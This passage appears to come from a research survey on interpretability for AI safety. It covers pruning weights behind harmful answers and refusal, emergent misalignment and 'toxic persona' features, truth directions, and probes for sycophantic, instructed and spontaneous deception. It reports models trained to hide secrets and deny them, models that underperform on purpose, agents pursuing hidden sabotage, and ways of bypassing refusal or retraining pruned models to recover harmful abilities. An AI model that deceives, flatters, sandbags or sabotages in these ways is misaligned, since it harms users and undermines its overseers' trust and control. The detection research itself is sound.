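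Ablating the main direction also had little effect, raising the share of safe replies from 89 to 91 percent. When Shah and colleagues removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe, the new probe could still identify harm accurately. The direction therefore captures only part of what the model represents about harm. Subtracting a multiple of the direction from the activations had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of one attack from 94 to 50 percent.

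### Abilities that pruning could not separate

If the same procedure could isolate any ability, we would learn little about harm from its success with harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues therefore also used it to find weights that helped the model answer 1,000 trivia questions. As they pruned more of these weights, factual accuracy and the ability to produce harmful answers declined at roughly the same rate in all three models. By contrast, pruning the weights identified for harmful answers greatly reduced the ability to produce them before factual accuracy fell much.

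They conclude that separability depends on the ability and not just on the method. This is reasonable, but their comparison is uneven. A useful harmful answer needs facts, while recalling the capital of France doesn't require the ability to write malware. We would therefore expect removing factual knowledge to damage harmful answers more than removing the ability to produce harmful answers damages factual recall, even if the two abilities used quite different weights. Measuring how the loss of factual knowledge affects grammar or arithmetic would better test how widely its weights are shared.

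Factual sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief when it would otherwise have answered correctly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found and pruned a tiny set of weights that supported this behavior. Sycophancy fell significantly and scores on general benchmarks changed little, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The weights behind sycophancy overlapped considerably with those behind accepting such corrections.

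This is probably because both involve revising an answer in light of new information. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar link in commercial models, which they tested with both correct and incorrect claims. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time and a credible source's claim 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. A model that resists its users' claims may simply be less likely to change its answers, whatever the source. As with financial advice, the damage appeared in the useful behavior closest to the target, which a general benchmark does not measure.

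### Writing harmful answers, refusing and recognizing harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether models need the same weights to understand why something like malware is dangerous as they do to write it. They pruned the weights for harmful answers, then asked the models to say whether a request was harmful and to explain why. The pruned models often refused to answer. Llama refused every request for an explanation, up from half before pruning, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen model refused 99 percent, up from 1 percent. The figures below show what the models could do when the researchers bypassed refusal.

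| Ability | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |

In this test, the models had almost completely lost the ability to produce harmful answers but could still recognize and explain harm fairly well. However, Llama wrongly labeled 32 percent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 percent, which is consistent with its refusals of ordinary financial questions. A developer who wanted to use such a model as a content moderator would have to correct this mislabeling.

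Pruning can impair either a model's ability to produce harmful answers or its ability to refuse without impairing the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. Pruning the weights for harmful answers raised Llama's refusal rate from 85 to 99 percent. Pruning weights that support refusal lowered the rate to 6 percent and left the model able to produce fluent harmful answers. The two abilities may still share other parts of the model.

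Another difference is that refusal depended on a narrow band of consecutive layers, whereas the weights for harmful answers were spread across much of the model's depth. Pruning within the band affected refusal as much as pruning throughout the model. Orgad and colleagues found no such band for harmful answers. In Llama, they had to prune within at least half of the layers to match the full effect, and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough.

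Refusal was less separate from understanding. When Orgad and colleagues pruned it, the quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 3.0 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.7 in Qwen. Qwen also failed to recognize 37 percent of harmful requests, up from 1 percent. They could not prune Llama's ability to detect harm without damaging the model generally, as its trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed too.

These side effects occurred even though the sets of weights for the four abilities barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. Pruning the weights for explanations in Qwen still raised the harmfulness of its answers from 0.17 to 0.51, perhaps because some of those weights also contribute to refusal without being among the most important for it.

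### How separability grows during training

Harmful answers are more separable in some models than in others, and the difference seems to come from training. OLMo 3 is useful for studying this because its developers published versions of the model from successive stages of training. In the early stages, the model learns to predict text, first from a broad collection, then from a more selective one, then from long documents. Next, it learns to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then to prefer the better answer in each pair it is shown (*direct preference optimization*). Finally, it is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

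At each stage, Orgad and colleagues looked for the greatest reduction in harmful answers that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. They ran one test in which the pruned model could still refuse. They also ran a stricter test that prevented refusal, but only on the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Reduction in harm, refusal possible | Reduction in harm, refusal not possible |
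|---|---|---|
| Broad text prediction | 37.1% | – |
| Selected text | 46.4% | – |
| Long documents | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seemed to work well as long as the model could refuse, but much of the effect came from an increase in refusals, from 46 to 96 percent of replies. When the model could not refuse, pruning removed little more than a third of the harm. Pruning could impair most of the model's ability to write harmful answers directly only after preference optimization. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first teaches the model to refuse and later concentrates its ability to produce harmful answers into fewer, more separable weights. They call this concentration mechanistic compression.

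Other models mostly fit this account. Under the more lenient test, pruning reduced harmful answers by 47.5 percent in the version of Llama trained only to predict text and by 92.2 percent in the finished version. Mistral-7B-Instruct learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and pruning reduced its harmful answers by only 12.2 percent under the strict test. The Qwen models were already separable before instruction training, with reductions above 93 percent. They also refused many requests at that stage, so their text data may have included examples of refusal.

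The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that safety training causes the separation, because each stage of OLMo's training changed many things besides safety. Preference optimization may matter because of its method, its data or the additional training. Training two copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without examples of refusal, would better isolate the cause. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such experiment.

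If the account is right, the overlap between harmful and useful abilities would not be fixed, and developers could train a language model so that a later intervention did less damage.

### What survives the pruning

The pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, so pruning leaves the rest of the mechanism and most of the knowledge in place, and anyone who can train the model can recover much of the lost ability. After Orgad and colleagues trained pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, the classifier again gave many of their answers high scores. Some of these answers had the form of a harmful reply without its substance. When asked to design a tool for generating fake reviews, the original Llama described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description. When another language model rated how useful the answers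 would be to a criminal, it tended to give lower scores to those from pruned models.

Model size also matters. Among Qwen2.5 models, pruning could not separate harm from ordinary ability at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion it could, but ordinary ability still fell significantly, and the trade-off was best at 14 and 32 billion. This trend is encouraging but comes from one family of models and one kind of bypass. Under the strongest bypass, the pruned 32-billion-weight model produced more harm than the pruned 14-billion one. Nobody has published the same test on the much larger models leading companies deploy. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as insight into how models work, not as a defense ready for use.

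### Emergent misalignment

A model can also give harmful answers that nobody asked for. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. This raises the question of whether these behaviors share circuitry, since a narrow change to the model spread to behaviors absent from the training data.

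In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit currency.

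To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the bad training. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased the most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

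Their explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, some of whom are more likely than others to give bad advice. Training on bad advice therefore strengthens those characters, along with the rest of their behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

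Misaligned models that share this feature still behave differently. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong data produced more satirical answers than training on subtly wrong data, and it activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction. The models seem to share one strong influence, alongside others that depend on what they learned.

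### Is there a general direction for misalignment?

Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported a single direction that controlled misalignment. They computed it as the average difference in activations between a misaligned model's good and bad answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it improved many different misaligned models. The directions from models trained on different data were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

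In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that such a direction is general. They noticed that the datasets in the earlier work all consisted of people asking for advice, so they also extracted directions from models trained on data in other formats.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
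| OLMo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the medical advice as code kept its content but reduced the similarity to 0.46. Format also affects how far misalignment spreads. When Li and colleagues changed the format of a dataset without changing its meaning, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average.

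An intervention supported their doubts. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Ablating the model's own direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, but ablating the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.28 percent. This result comes from a single pair of datasets in one model, and ablating random directions would help show whether the increase had anything to do with misalignment. Still, a safety intervention from one setting clearly did harm in another.

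Li and colleagues suggest that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. For each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the original model's activations to measure how far test prompts were from the training prompts. After training, more distant prompts tended to get less malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 using the best layer for each combination. Models that were only told to act evil did not consistently show this pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment spreads unevenly and that activations from before training can predict where it will appear.

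These findings limit the persona explanation but do not refute it. The toxic persona feature was active in GPT-4o after training on either code or advice, which is hard to explain by similarity of format alone. But even if many misaligned models share a feature, it may not account for most of the misalignment in each of them, and GPT-4o may differ from the smaller open models.

The effect can also depend on details unrelated to morality. Wang and colleagues realigned GPT-4o, which had been trained on insecure code, with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a similar, apparently almost immediate realignment depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. A mechanism inferred from a few datasets may partly reflect such incidental features of the data.

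### Pruning before the bad training

Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment through weights instead of directions. They trained a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and collected its answers to questions it had not seen. They used these answers to score the weights, pruned the highest-scoring ones from the original model, and then trained the pruned model on the bad advice. This tests whether misalignment can still spread without the weights it would otherwise depend on.

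An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training. Pruning reduced such answers in every model and for every subject, whereas pruning random weights did not. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the training subject just as well as the unpruned ones, so pruning limited how far the behavior spread without blocking the training itself. In one case, however, pruning for extreme sports significantly worsened the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's performance on code.

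The effect usually carried over from one subject to another. Weights found with bad medical advice, for instance, could be used to reduce misalignment caused by a different kind of bad advice, and the sets of weights for the three subjects overlapped more with each other than with those for trivia. However, all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found that they lie close together in the models' activations. Orgad and colleagues left out insecure code because it seldom causes emergent misalignment in the general-purpose models they used. Their results therefore show sharing between subjects but don't show whether it extends across formats. Li and colleagues found that the directions differed most between formats.

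Orgad and colleagues now describe the weights for harmful answers as distinct from those for emergent misalignment. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, proposed that the compression of harmful abilities explains emergent misalignment. If all kinds of harm depend on the same few weights, training that engages them in one subject might affect the rest. Later experiments do not support this explanation. Pruning the weights for harmful answers before training that normally causes misalignment reduced it only occasionally, and by much less than pruning the weights specific to misalignment.

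Behavioral evidence from Wang and colleagues also supports this. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests gave misaligned answers to 7 percent of their questions, all in a few narrow areas. It became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice. A model can therefore be willing to help with harmful requests without giving harmful answers that no one asked for. Disabling the weights behind either failure gives little protection against the other.

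## Honesty: general signals for detection and narrower ones for control

Readers can usually tell from a reply whether a model refused a request or wrote something harmful. Dishonesty is harder to recognize because it depends on what the model represents as true. A model is *honest* if it says what it represents as true, even if that is false. For example, a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but mistaken if it represents Sydney as the capital. It is dishonest if it represents Canberra as the capital but says "Sydney" because the user seems to prefer that answer.

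Developers could use an internal signal of honesty in a probe that warns them when a model says something it represents as false, or to steer the model toward honest answers. A direction that is excellent for detection may still be useless for control, because steering works only if the direction affects what the model says.

### Is there one truth direction?

To find a truth direction, researchers typically give a model many true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and train a probe to separate the two groups using the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reviews the early results. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that such directions generalized to statements with other topics and sentence structures. However, probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones, such as "The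 city of Paris is not in Australia".

Bürger and colleagues, also in 2024, explained this failure with two directions. One separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. The other also separates them, but reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements can rely on either direction, because both fit its training data.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu and colleagues also found that a probe's training data affects how well it transfers. A probe trained on a single popular dataset had close to chance accuracy on some others. Probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence of a universal truthfulness signal.

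Other researchers doubt that there is a general truth signal. A 2025 study led by Orgad, separate from the later work on pruning, found that probes often failed to transfer between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues reported that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only when their directions were aligned. Probes for three sets of factual questions did transfer to one another. Azizian and colleagues describe the other directions as nearly orthogonal, but a cosine somewhat below 0.5 can still reflect a good deal of shared structure, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0.

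Marks and Tegmark probed for whether a statement in the prompt was true, while Orgad and Azizian probed for whether the model's own answer was correct. A probe for correct answers might partly measure the model's confidence. Neither kind of probe directly measures honesty, since an honest answer can be wrong.

Most of this research scores probes by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a lie detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every lie scores lower than every honest answer. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

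Poulis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe for simple statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On the negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but by the middle layers it worked on both kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues' two directions were about equally important at layer 12, the layer they had studied. The direction that reverses with "not" dominated in earlier layers, and the general one in later layers. A study of a single layer could therefore find strong evidence for or against a general truth direction, depending on the layer.

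Difficulty also affects how well a probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The longer lists also made the sentences longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

The wording of the prompt also changed the result. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each simple statement, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Yet a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred better to factual statements with the question than without it. Transfer was weak without the question, but the average AUROC was 0.96 when the prompt included this or a similar instruction.

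### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because a model has some truth directions that work in almost every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain may combine several of these, so it can fail in other domains even if a general direction exists, or succeed there even if domain-specific ones exist too.

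They tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, such as whether an action was wrong

They also built a dataset of *sycophantic lying*, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics to get its normal answers. Then they asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favored one option. If the model had chosen A but switched to D when the user favored D, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they used cases in which the user favored the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in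 both cases, so a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement alone.

In the *expectation-inverted* dataset, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted its true statements as lies because they defied the user's expectations. This use of "lie" is debatable, since a model that says what it represents as true is honest by the usual definition, even if someone has asked it to pretend.

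| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Either kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

Probes trained on one of the five truth types transferred well to the others, but hardly at all to the two kinds of lying. Transfer to older deception tests, which involved insider trading, role-playing and deliberate underperformance, was uneven. The low score in the last row makes sense because the expectation-inverted dataset reverses the label for truth. A probe that tracked only the facts would get every answer backward when transferred between that dataset and the others.

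Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that general directions exist and that the narrower probes failed to find them. The joint probe must measure something other than factual truth, because a measure of factual truth could not fit the reversed labels.

A joint probe can succeed in every domain even if the domains share nothing. Suppose true and false statements differ only along one axis, while honest and sycophantic answers differ only along a second, perpendicular axis. A probe along either axis would perform at chance on the other task, but a probe along the direction halfway between them would work on both. The joint probe could therefore be a sum of separate signals, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. It was also trained on examples from every domain,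 so its high scores do not show that it would catch a new kind of lie.

### Comparing directions that matter to the data

Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity makes truth directions look less alike than they are. The activations in their main model have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still classify every statement the same way, because the activations barely vary there.

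They instead used the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which gives more weight to dimensions along which the data vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)),

where a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Leaving out Σ gives the ordinary cosine. Take two directions, a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to be nearly opposite. If the first dimension has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The two probes would rank most of the data in a similar order.

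Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variance in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with several kinds of data, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 95 percent, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 1 percent.

The close fit is less surprising because the formula is algebraically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates those data well and another gives nearly the same scores, the second must separate them well too. The measure is good evidence that low ordinary cosines exaggerate the differences between truth directions, but it requires a probe already trained on the test domain, so developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will catch a kind of lie for which they have no examples.

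### Separating general and specific directions

To isolate directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, projected its direction out of the activations and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this produced a series of orthogonal directions, each of which worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on insider trading.

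Next, they removed directions that smaller groups of domains shared. Finally, they trained a separate probe for each domain on the remaining activations. Most of these probes still worked well in their own domain but did little better than chance in the others. The order of the stages matters because a probe trained on empirical statements from the start would probably pick up the general signal too, and would then transfer well even though it also contained domain-specific information.

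Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that some types of truth share but others don't. They erased all the information a linear probe could use to identify one type, then trained new probes for the other types. Each new probe was still perfect on its own type but now transferred to only some of the others. Which transfers failed depended on both the type erased and the type used for training. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six types.

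### Which directions change the answer?

To find out whether the model uses its truth directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along general and specific ones while it considered 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as the name of another person, and measured

diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favored the correct answer, and minimal when it favored the wrong one. Steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than correcting its mistakes.

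Effective specific directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the probability of the correct one about the same. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong answer's probability more.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. If so, general directions would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. This is plausible, and it fits the possibility that the joint probe combines separate signals. But the test used only factual questions. Many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying, which these questions don't involve.

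The results for individual directions favor this simpler explanation. The sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did, so a direction can be specific and still not help. A direction may work better when it comes from a task like the one it is used on. The factual questions gave the model no reason to lie, so the experiment tested how well it told correct answers from wrong ones, not whether steering makes a model honest. A fairer test would also steer models while users pressed them to endorse false answers, and check whether the sycophancy direction then did better than the general and factual ones. The experiment also used a model with 8 billion weights, while the main evidence for the directions came from one with 70 billion.

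### How post-training changes sycophancy

Sycophantic lies may be hard to detect partly because of *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of their truth types, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lying before and after post-training. Before it, the AUROC was 0.74 for both the 70-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Llama. Afterward, it was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other truth types also became less similar.

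Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers limited the size of the probes' weights more strongly. Even before post-training, the probes were far from reliable at detecting sycophantic lies. A developer who wants to detect these lies at any stage of training probably needs examples of them.

Chat models are also more sycophantic than the models they come from, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain this. The evidence is only correlational, so post-training could separate the representations and increase sycophancy through independent mechanisms. The researchers did not test whether bringing the representations back together would reduce sycophancy.

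The chat version of the larger Llama was not especially sycophantic on these questions, switching to the user's answer 8.5 percent of the time. It switched less often when its original answer was correct or when it was more confident. Even so, removing sycophancy may have drawbacks, as it did when Shapira and colleagues removed it by pruning.

### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Researchers train most deception probes on models they have told to lie, because such lies are easy to produce and label. Developers are more concerned about *spontaneous* deception, where the model deceives without being told to. A common training method compares the model's activations on the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive. Leaving the statement unfinished keeps the probe from learning to detect whether the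 statement is true.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied these instructions to target 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. They tested the probes on ten datasets in Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe, 0.721 for the best single alternative, and 0.797 when they chose the best targeted probe for each dataset. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on that dataset. In a fairer test, they generated examples of each kind of deception and compared the probe designed for it with the standard one. The targeted probe did better for 12 of the 16 kinds.

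Of the 16 probes, those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores, and most of the rest fell into two other groups. Deception seems to have several partly shared signals, much like the truth types that Ying and colleagues studied.

Some signals that seem to indicate deception may reflect only the wording of a reply. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) computed directions from the difference between a model's activations when playing deceptive characters and when playing honest ones. They tested the directions on replies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In Llama-3.3-70B, a direction built from characters who deny what they know flagged 88 percent of false denials, but also 95 percent of honest denials.

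Among replies with exactly the same words, the three main directions had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72, while random directions reached 0.733. The random directions probably scored that high because the false and honest denials followed different questions. A direction can therefore have an AUROC well above chance because it responds to something other than lying.

Al Zami and colleagues did better with a direction for knowledge. They gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, followed both with the same scripted denial, and took the difference in activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in Llama and Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.840, and narrowly in Qwen. It failed to separate them in Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies. More varied data helped Ying and colleagues, but here pooling many kinds of role-play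 questions gave a slightly worse direction than using the best single kind, with an average AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.911.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two settings in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to, and a language model judged whether the replies to the second kind were deceptive. The deception directions from the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabricating information and 0.44 for omitting it, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. Probes were scored by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a probe catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 98 percent on instructed deception, while the best score for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous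 deception was 89 percent.

The weaker transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception is a problem because developers usually need transfer in that direction. Transfer was much worse when the probe had to identify the kind of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly labeled only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it also detects the more obvious instructed kind.

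*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more serious failure. When models were instructed to deceive, the detector scored a deceptive reply higher than a truthful reply in the same scenario 90 to 100 percent of the time. For spontaneous deception, the figure was 54 to 61 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model and 53 to 72 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one. At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the detector caught 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger model's. The researchers describe the missed lies as subtle, so there may have been little to detect. Luikham's scenarios stated the relevant fact in the prompt, which may have made deception easier to detect.

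### Models trained to lie

Another way to study uninstructed lies is to train a model to have a secret and deny it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute warn that such training may only teach the model to repeat a false answer, without representing it as false. They therefore trained 13 models that revealed their secrets in their reasoning but denied them in their replies. For example, one model reasoned that its user was female and used feminine forms in a French translation, but said it had no information about the user's gender.

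The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. "Prompted lies" are lies the original models told because of their instructions.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

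The first probe retained some ability to rank lies above honest answers on the trained models, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the threshold chosen on ordinary replies no longer separated them well. It also did badly when the researchers put the gender secret in the original model's instructions instead of training it in, so the kind of lie caused at least part of the failure. The probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" worked well with those instructions, which suggests that training the secret into the model caused that probe's decline.

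A language model that read the reasoning as well as the reply had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors this model because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret. They also found an error in how an influential earlier study set its threshold. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies that study's probe caught from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent, with 1 percent of honest answers wrongly flagged.

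Larger probes with more training data have since done much better on most of the same trained models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected about 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that contradicted something the model should know. They trained probes that could combine information from several layers and many tokens, then tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models and just above 0.8 for the two with gender secrets. It was only 0.63 for the remaining model, which was trained to do badly at mathematics, though the researchers found evidence that this model may not represent its denials as false.

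The larger probes may not account for all of the detection performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared its activations for "Yes" and "No". Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two answers worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both methods. The follow-up question itself may bring out much of the signal.

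The researchers also trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2 percent when it gave the same denial to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free-tier customers. If so, a detector could miss a dangerous tendency because nothing in the test activated it.

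Probes trained on the same data also worked on *agents*, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The probes detected hidden sabotage with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of data. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the hidden tasks, so this is strong evidence of transfer from conversations to agents, but not from instructed to spontaneous deception.

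### Steering away from deception

Luikham also tested whether steering carries over between instructed and spontaneous deception. The table gives deception scores out of 100, as rated by a language model, when Llama was steered away from deception with directions from each setting.

| Prompts | No steering | Direction from instructed deception | Direction from spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|---|
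| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Steering directions from instructed deception transferred better than those from spontaneous deception, the reverse of the pattern for probes. Luikham suggests that an explicit instruction produces a stronger signal and so steers the model more forcefully. In the few scenarios where the model had fabricated something without being told to, the instructed direction made 97 percent of replies honest, compared with 86 percent for the spontaneous direction and 35 percent for random directions. The result for random directions shows that some of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

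Probes detected deception best on the tokens of the reply, while the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception, with a balanced accuracy of 53 percent, and the directions from the two settings were almost at right angles. Yet each direction could reduce deception in the other setting. Two directions can therefore have related effects without pointing the same way, as with harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B.

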